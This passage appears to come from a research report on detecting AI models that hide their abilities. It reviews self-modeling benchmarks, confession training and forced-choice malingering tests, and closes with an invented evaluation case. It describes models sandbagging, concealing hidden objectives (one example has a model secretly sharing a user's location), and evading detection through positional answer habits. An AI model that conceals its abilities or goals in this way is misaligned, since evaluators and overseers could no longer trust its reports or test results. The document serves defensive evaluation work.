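Adapters produce descriptions, which someone has to compare with the model's behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) instead used questions whose correct answers can be determined from the model's own behaviour. Their benchmark, published in August, has nine types of question. In one, the model estimates how likely it is to answer a problem correctly. In another, it predicts whether a change to the prompt would alter its answer. To check this prediction,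 the researchers run both prompts several times and compare the most common answers.

Leading models made some surprising mistakes. The researchers chose the examples in the table because they were failures, so the table doesn't indicate how common such mistakes are.

| Model | Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Would a misleading statement added to a mathematics problem change your answer? | No | Changed in 9 of 10 attempts |
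| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same question | No | Changed in 10 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would a request for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" affect whether your program uses a loop? | No | Loops in 2 of 5 programs before, 5 of 5 after |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | How often would your program use one of these built-in functions? | 92% | 1 of 5 programs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | How likely are you to give the official answer to this question? | 60% | 0 of 5 attempts |

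The question in the last row included the official answer, so the model only had to predict whether it would give that answer. Predicting whether it will answer correctly is harder, because the model isn't given the right answer.

Raw accuracy can be misleading on these questions. If a model's answer changes in only 5 per cent of cases, it can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which knows how often each outcome occurs for that model but ignores the particular example:

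skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score.

A skill of zero means that the model's reports are no better than the dummy's. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. The highest possible skill is 1 minus the dummy's score, not the 1 that Zeng and colleagues use when they describe this result as far from the ceiling. In the example above, a perfect model would have a skill of only 0.05. The result shows that models have some self-knowledge, but it doesn't mean they have 15 per cent of perfect self-knowledge.

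A conditional ability has a trigger, which is a change to the prompt that turns failure into success. A model that could predict which changes would affect its answers could point an evaluator to the trigger. If the evaluator already suspects a particular phrase, adding it and running the test is better than asking the model. Asking is more useful when there are thousands of candidates or each run takes days. In another type of question in the benchmark, the model has to write a change that would alter its own answer. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess the trigger, and can check the suggestion by running it.

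The benchmark tests ordinary edits, such as an added instruction, but a secret password would be much harder to find. If one edit in 1,000 unlocks an ability, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 99.9 per cent of the time and never finds the trigger. An evaluator would need to know how often the model detects the edits that do change its behaviour, as well as its overall accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to improve the reports. Another model proposed edits to questions from about 100 datasets. The model in training answered the original and edited versions, and earned a reward for correctly predicting whether each edit affected its answer. Training on the full mixture of question types raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on questions from four sources not used in training. Training on one question type often helped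 with others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably. Training on long conversations instead of single questions helped Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen worse.

The improvement may not come from introspection. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself could, although one pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour. The source of the knowledge may not matter for predicting the effect of an ordinary edit, but it does matter for a trigger that exists in only one model.

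Some evidence suggests that training can improve a model's reports about its own peculiarities. In *Self-interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained models to state accurately how much weight they gave to different features in a set of choices. The models then became more accurate about how they weighed features in other choices, where nobody had trained them to have particular preferences.

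### Training a model to admit what it is hiding

Better self-knowledge helps only if the model reports it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried to make GPT-4.1 more willing to confess by training it to admit simple factual errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, which gave 770 training examples. After every answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model learns to reply honestly. None of the examples mentions hidden objectives.

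The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective in its instructions and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the model planned a day trip while secretly arranging to share the user's location with an outsider. Afterwards, they asked whether it had hidden goals. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted and precision is the share of its admissions that were true. The trained model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases. The original model denied every hidden objective and scored 0. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

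To understand the effect, Li and colleagues changed the training data. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model learned only to admit false answers that someone else had written for it, so it had to learn to give false answers itself and then admit them. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On very hard questions that the model always got wrong, training it to admit its real errors largely failed, but training it to stand by its mistaken answers restored much of the effect.

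This suggests that the training makes a model more likely to report its beliefs but does not make those beliefs more accurate, so it probably would not correct overconfidence. A model that wrongly believed it could complete a repair would still report that it could.

The experiment also does not show whether the method would work on sandbagging that a model had learned in training. The secret objectives were written in the prompt, and Li and colleagues caution that objectives acquired in training may behave differently. A model might pursue such an objective without being able to state it. Confessing also meant disobeying the instruction to keep the secret, and the training made the model less obedient to its system instructions. When a user's request conflicted with those instructions, the model followed them 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent before the training. Li and colleagues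 think this contributed to the confessions but was unlikely to be the main cause.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from performance. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, the confession, which graders judge only on honesty. A model that admits to sandbagging therefore gains reward instead of losing it, which removes one reason to hide the behaviour. But graders still have to judge whether the confession is true, and this is difficult when the sandbagging leaves no visible trace.

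Less specialised methods can also help. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making lying models honest. The most effective were fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people and prompts that encourage honesty. An evaluator can try the prompts on any model with little effort.

### Access, changes to the model and concealment

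Attaching an introspection adapter requires access to a model's weights. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so a developer has to make a new set of fine-tuned copies for each new base model. Once trained, the adapter takes few resources to use on many fine-tuned versions of that model. Li and colleagues needed less access because they trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. An outside evaluator could do the same with any model that its developer offers through such a service.

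Even with full access, adapters are better at describing what fine-tuning added than what was already in the model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviour came from later fine-tuning, the models described it in 22 and 26 per cent of responses. When it was already in the base model during the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. This is a serious limitation for capability evaluation, because many of a model's abilities come from its original training.

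Blandfort and Pawar found in fine-tuning experiments that training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it describes. Zeng and colleagues mostly trained their models to predict answers recorded before training. They repeated part of the work with answers updated during training and found no significant difference in performance, which supports their use of the earlier answers.

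A developer can avoid much of this problem by leaving the tested model unchanged. An evaluator can run the capability test without an introspection adapter and attach it only for the interview. In a similar setup, Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks and the trained version answer questions about the transcripts. Detection of hidden objectives fell slightly, and recovery of details fell more. The trained version also became easier to mislead when the instructions gave an innocent cover story.

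It is less clear how well trained reports would work on a model that is determined to conceal something. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and the adapter still obtained correct descriptions from most of them. But a model trained to deny a behaviour may have learned the denial as a reflex, without believing it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that this makes many earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. They surveyed seven families of trained model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Correct reports from a model that denies by reflex are weaker evidence that the method would work on one that knows the truth and deliberately hides it. They also built 13 models whose written reasoning confirms that they believe the opposite of what they say, and these would be a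 stricter test for trained self-reports.

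## Designing a test that combines performance and self-report

A model's denial that it has an ability may be false, and asking more questions often can't show whether it is. Psychologists have the same problem with people who claim to have lost their memory or sight. They compare the person's claim with results from a test on which real and pretended loss should produce different scores.

### Scoring worse than chance

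In a forced-choice test, a person has to pick an answer even if they claim not to know it. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, so their chance of being wrong ten times in a row would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The suspect therefore almost certainly knew the right answers and avoided them.

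Examiners use the same method with defendants who say they can't remember a crime. As *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* explains, they take details from police reports or witness statements and offer each one alongside a plausible false alternative. A person with real amnesia should choose correctly about half the time.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40 to 60 per cent of fakers and clears about 95 per cent of genuine performers. Around 40 per cent of fakers choose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45 to 50 per cent guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers so that their score looks like chance. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* adds that people who notice the task is easy may recognise its purpose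 and perform normally. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of these tests.

Orthey and colleagues tested whether people who fake random answers can be detected. They asked 73 students to pretend to be red-green colour-blind and pick the green square in each of 100 pairs, and analysed only students who had tried to look random. With ordinary squares, the total score couldn't distinguish the students from simulated guessers (AUROC 0.53). Counting how often they switched between right and wrong answers worked better (0.69), because people switch too often when they imitate chance.

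Half the students saw squares that varied in transparency, which would make no difference to someone who couldn't tell red from green. The variation influenced many of the fakers, and 28 per cent of them showed a statistically significant bias, compared with 5 per cent of the simulated guessers. An evaluator could similarly label a model's test questions "introductory" or "expert" at random. If the model really lacks the knowledge, the labels shouldn't affect its score. Nobody knows whether language models faking ignorance would show the same kind of bias as people.

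### Sincere denials

A person can also sincerely deny an ability they have. People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, and they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. But when they have to choose an answer, they identify things there more often than chance would predict. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric et al., 2022) describes a long dispute over the cause. Some researchers think these patients process what is in front of them without being conscious of it. Others think they have very poor conscious vision and are too cautious to call it seeing.

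In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues tested a woman who had lost sight in the upper right of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They showed her a triangle, a circle or a square, and asked which it was and whether she had seen it. In the blind area she identified 18 of 33 shapes, where guessing would give 11, but said she had seen only 7. Her yes-or-no answers had no statistically reliable relation to her accuracy. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a four-point scale from "not seen" to "clear image". This time her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, as it did in the healthy part of her visual field.

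Overgaard and colleagues conclude that their patient had weak conscious vision and set too high a threshold for saying yes. Their study tested one patient on a small number of trials, and Derrien and colleagues cite evidence for the other view. Some patients report no awareness in the blind area even when they perform as well there as in the sighted area.

An evaluator can learn from the experiment without resolving that dispute. A denial is a reason to test the ability with forced choices. A self-report on a scale may also contain information that a yes-or-no answer loses, as Ferrara found with one language model.

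### Forced choice for a language model

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses will get 25 right on average, and its chance of getting 14 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 14) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.005, summing over k from 0 to 14.

A score of 14 or below would therefore be strong evidence that the model recognises correct answers and avoids them. The threshold has to be stricter if the evaluator runs many tests, because a model that guessed every answer in 20 subjects would have about a 10 per cent chance of scoring that low in at least one.

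Only a fairly knowledgeable model can score so badly. If it knows K of the 100 answers, avoids all of those and guesses the rest, it will average (100 − K)/4 correct answers. A model that knows 44 answers would therefore average 14 this way, but about 58 if it answered honestly. Even so, the test would catch it only about half the time.

Before interpreting a low score, the evaluator has to rule out a preference for certain answer positions as the cause. A model that knew nothing and always chose C would score 12 if C were correct for 12 questions. Making each position correct for exactly 25 questions prevents this, because a model that always chooses the same position then scores 25.

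A model told to underperform can keep favouring the same option position even when the answers are rearranged. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Llama-3-8B was told to underperform on questions with ten options each. It chose option E 51 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent of the time after the researcher moved every answer to a new position. It got 72 per cent of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4 per cent when it was at A. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares checks for this kind of response to those in the MMPI-3, a psychological questionnaire whose users check whether the answers are valid before interpreting the results.

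A model that answers honestly can also score below chance if it has learned a popular misconception, because it will keep choosing the wrong answers that match it. Medical or legal questions might have this problem, though coins don't. An evaluator can try the questions on weaker models first and remove those for which the models tend to choose the same wrong answer.

The first trial of the method on language models was discouraging. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested three small models on four subjects, again with ten options per question. When the models were told to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. But when told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen-2.5-7B got only 2.4 per cent right in economics, where guessing would give 10 per cent. It could recognise and avoid correct answers, but didn't do so when given only a general instruction to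 do badly. Larger models may sandbag more deliberately.

The test cannot detect a model that aims for 25 correct answers or for the score of a weaker model. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that sandbaggers trained to copy a real weaker model's answers were harder to detect than those trained from instructions to underperform. A score above 14 is therefore no evidence that a model is performing as well as it can, and the evaluator needs other methods to check.

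### Fixing the plan in advance

An evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find an analysis that supports a preferred conclusion. Researchers in medicine and psychology reduce this problem through pre-registration, filing their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts this practice to AI. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators file the plan in a time-stamped archive at the end of the third phase and explain every departure from it in their final report.

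Departures from a registered plan are acceptable as long as readers can see them. The option-order study shows why registration is useful. In its registered main test, Llama would count as following position if it gave the same letter for more than half the questions after the answers moved. The figure was 37 per cent, so the study reports an ambiguous result, even though its other planned measures pointed clearly to a position habit. The author now thinks the threshold was badly chosen. Without the registration, readers might have seen only the clearer measures.

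The plan for a test of hidden abilities should list each possible cause of a low score and the result that would support it. PREP-Eval allows evaluators to keep the plan private or share it only with trusted reviewers. This is sensible here because a published plan could help a developer prepare for the test or end up in a model's training data. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not suit very short deadlines or purely exploratory work.

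### The steps of the combined test

Once the plan is on file, the evaluator can follow these steps. They come from the studies described so far, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

1. Collect forecasts in a separate session. The model sees each task and gives its probability of success but doesn't attempt the task. If it made the forecast and the attempt in one conversation, it might adjust its work to match its forecast.
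2. Measure a baseline. The evaluator runs the tasks in one ordinary set-up and repairs the failures that METR's method classes as spurious, so that a crashed tool doesn't count as a missing ability.
3. Vary the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the stated stakes, one at a time. If everything changed at once, nobody could tell which change had raised the score. The evaluator then combines the changes that helped, since some may work better together.
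4. Try likely triggers, such as other languages, dates, file names and the system prompts that customers use. An ability may appear only under one of these conditions, though the results say nothing about triggers outside the sample.
5. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct demonstrations and test it on different questions. A single demonstration restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers in the auditing game. Using different questions prevents the model from raising its score by repeating answers it has just learned.
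6. Run the same steps on a reference model that the evaluator has reason to trust. Better prompts and extra training also improve honest models, so the evaluator needs to know how large an ordinary improvement is.
7. Ask about effort after recording the scores, so that the question can't influence them. The wording should be neutral and the answer should be a number on a scale.
8. Ask the forecast and effort questions again about AI systems in general. If the answers are the same, the self-reports may contain nothing specific to this model.

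The stakes in step 3 need careful wording, so the evaluator could use three notes of similar length and tone, saying that a high score leads to the model's release, prevents it or has no effect on it. In Below-Chance Blindness, a warning that the test was high-stakes and closely scrutinised changed scores by at most about 2 points. If a model does worse only when a high score would prevent its release, the stated consequence is a more likely cause than the serious tone.

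Step 5 also needs a control, because demonstrations show a model the format of the test as well as the answers. The evaluator can train another copy on questions from an unrelated subject in the same format. If that copy improves just as much, the format was probably the problem.

The reference model should be close in ability to the model being tested, unlike the blue team's small trusted model in the auditing game. Several reference models would be better than one, which may have peculiarities of its own.

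### What access the steps require

Outside evaluators can run only the steps that a developer's access rules allow. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, read its raw reasoning and use a version that doesn't refuse. AL2 adds fine-tuning on their own data and the probabilities the model gives to each word. AL3 adds full access to the model's internal activity.

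| Part of the test | Access needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Topics the developer left out of the training data, and areas covered by safety training | AL1 |
| Forecasts, baseline, varied set-ups, triggers, questions about effort and AI in general | Queries, preferably with the raw reasoning and a version that doesn't refuse | AL1 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Training on the evaluator's own examples | AL2 |
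| More exact forced-choice results | Probability of each answer option | AL2 |
| Probes for deception or sandbagging (optional) | Internal activity | AL3 |

The evaluator needs the same access to the reference model.

An evaluator with AL1 access can do everything except the fine-tuning, which has been the most reliable way to recover hidden abilities. The developer could fine-tune the model to the evaluator's instructions and hand over the result. This is better than no fine-tuning, but a developer that wants a low score would have little reason to do it well.

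Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2 access without serious security risks. They also report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried AL3 access on a closed model.

Time is often the tighter limit. Under the code of practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. With so little time, an evaluator should probably run the baseline and the fine-tuning on both models and skip most of the variations.

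### An invented case

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model, Kestrel, can find security flaws in programs. The institute has AL2 access and 200 questions with four options each. It uses 100 questions for demonstrations and trying out changes, and keeps the other 100 for scoring, with the correct answer placed equally often in each position. The reference model is Wren, an older model of similar general ability that has been in public use for a year without signs of sandbagging.

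Under the registered plan, 14 or fewer correct answers count as evidence that a model is avoiding answers it knows. Kestrel's improvement after training counts as evidence of a hidden ability if it is at least 20 points larger than Wren's. An effort rating of 7 or less out of 10 counts as a report of holding back.

| Measurement | Kestrel | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 62% | 70% |
| Baseline score | 31 | 49 |
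| Best combination of prompt and tools | 36 | 54 |
| Best result with a likely trigger | 34 | 51 |
| After training on unrelated questions in the same format | 35 | 51 |
| After training on four correct demonstrations | 63 | 57 |
| Effort rating | 6 | 9 |

The institute cannot tell from Kestrel's baseline score of 31 whether the model is sandbagging. The score is well above 14, and a model that guessed would score at least 31 about 10 per cent of the time. With only this score, the institute might conclude that Kestrel knows almost nothing about security flaws.

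The demonstrations change that conclusion. If a model knows K answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is K + (100 − K)/4, so

K = (4 × score − 100)/3.

This gives about 8 known answers at baseline and 51 after training. Four demonstrations could hardly have taught Kestrel the answers to more than 40 unrelated questions. The format was probably not the obstacle either, since training on other questions in the same format raised Kestrel's score by only 4 points.

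Kestrel gained 32 points from the demonstrations and Wren gained 8. The 24-point difference exceeds the registered threshold, but it comes from only 100 questions. If we treat the four scores as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 43 points. Because each model answered the same questions before and after training, the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

Wren overestimated its baseline score by 21 points and Kestrel by 31, so most of Kestrel's gap could be ordinary overconfidence. This weakens the case that Kestrel's forecast of 62 per cent reflected its real ability all along, even though the forecast is very close to its score of 63 after training.

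The order of the forecasts is more informative. Suppose Kestrel's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.51 against its baseline results and 0.64 against its results after training. The first figure means little, because most of its correct baseline answers were lucky guesses that Kestrel could not have predicted. The second shows that the forecasts partly predict which questions the trained copy can answer. But when Kestrel forecasts how AI systems in general would do, the AUROC is 0.63. Its forecasts therefore seem to reflect how hard the questions are for most models rather than knowledge of a hidden ability.

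### From evidence to a probability

The institute now knows that Kestrel can do much better than its baseline score, but it still has to judge whether Kestrel was concealing the ability. Suppose it initially put the probability of concealment at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. To update the odds, it multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is from a concealing model than from an honest one.

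Suppose an effort rating as low as Kestrel's is twice as likely from a concealing model as from an honest one, which is roughly the ratio for claims of sandbagging made with the introspection adapter. The odds of concealment become 2 to 9, so the probability rises only from 10 to about 18 per cent. Most low ratings still come from honest models because there are so many more of them.

The improvement after training is stronger evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of concealing models and 10 per cent of honest ones would improve by this much more than a reference model. The likelihood ratio is 6, so this evidence alone raises the odds of concealment from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. If the institute also multiplied by 2 for the effort rating, the odds would be 12:9, a probability of 57 per cent.

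That second multiplication is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the model is concealing. For evidence A and B, the combined ratio is

P(A | concealing)/P(A | honest) × P(B | A, concealing)/P(B | A, honest).

The second fraction measures how much B adds for someone who already knows A. If the same thing causes both, B may add very little.

Suppose some models have a habit of exaggerating their abilities. They forecast high scores and, when they do badly, report that they could have tried harder. If 60 per cent of concealing models and 30 per cent of honest ones have this habit, and only models with the habit give either report, each report has a likelihood ratio of 2. But the high forecast already shows that the model has the habit, so the later report about effort adds no information. The correct probability of concealment is still 18 per cent,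 whereas multiplying the odds by 2 twice would give 31 per cent.

Repeating a question makes this error much worse. If a model says ten times that it held back and the institute doubles the odds each time, the odds become 1,024 to 9, and the calculated probability that it held back exceeds 99 per cent. But the ten answers probably all come from the same tendency in one model, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

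Kestrel's effort rating and its improvement after training may not be independent evidence, because its low baseline score could have affected both. If Kestrel could see its answers when the institute asked about effort, it may have noticed how weak they were and lowered its rating. A low baseline also leaves more room for improvement. The institute should therefore report a probability of concealment between 40 and 57 per cent, depending on how much the rating adds to the other evidence. It shouldn't count the gap between forecast and score as a third piece of evidence, because the same low baseline produced that gap.

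Even this range depends on the assumed ratio of 6. With a ratio of 3, the improvement after training would give a probability of only 25 per cent. To measure the ratio properly, researchers would need many more concealing and honest models of a similar kind than the auditing game had. The institute should publish its assumptions with the result so that others can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

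The institute can decide on safeguards without a better estimate. It should treat Kestrel as able to answer at least 63 of the 100 questions, since a user who could fine-tune it might recover the same ability with four examples.

The next step is to ask the developer whether it tried to remove knowledge of security flaws from Kestrel. Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt to remove knowledge from a model can leave the ability in place and only suppress it in ordinary use. That would explain both the low baseline and the large improvement, even if Kestrel did not underperform deliberately. If the developer did try this, deliberate concealment should seem less likely, but the developer would still have to deal with an ability it thought it had removed.
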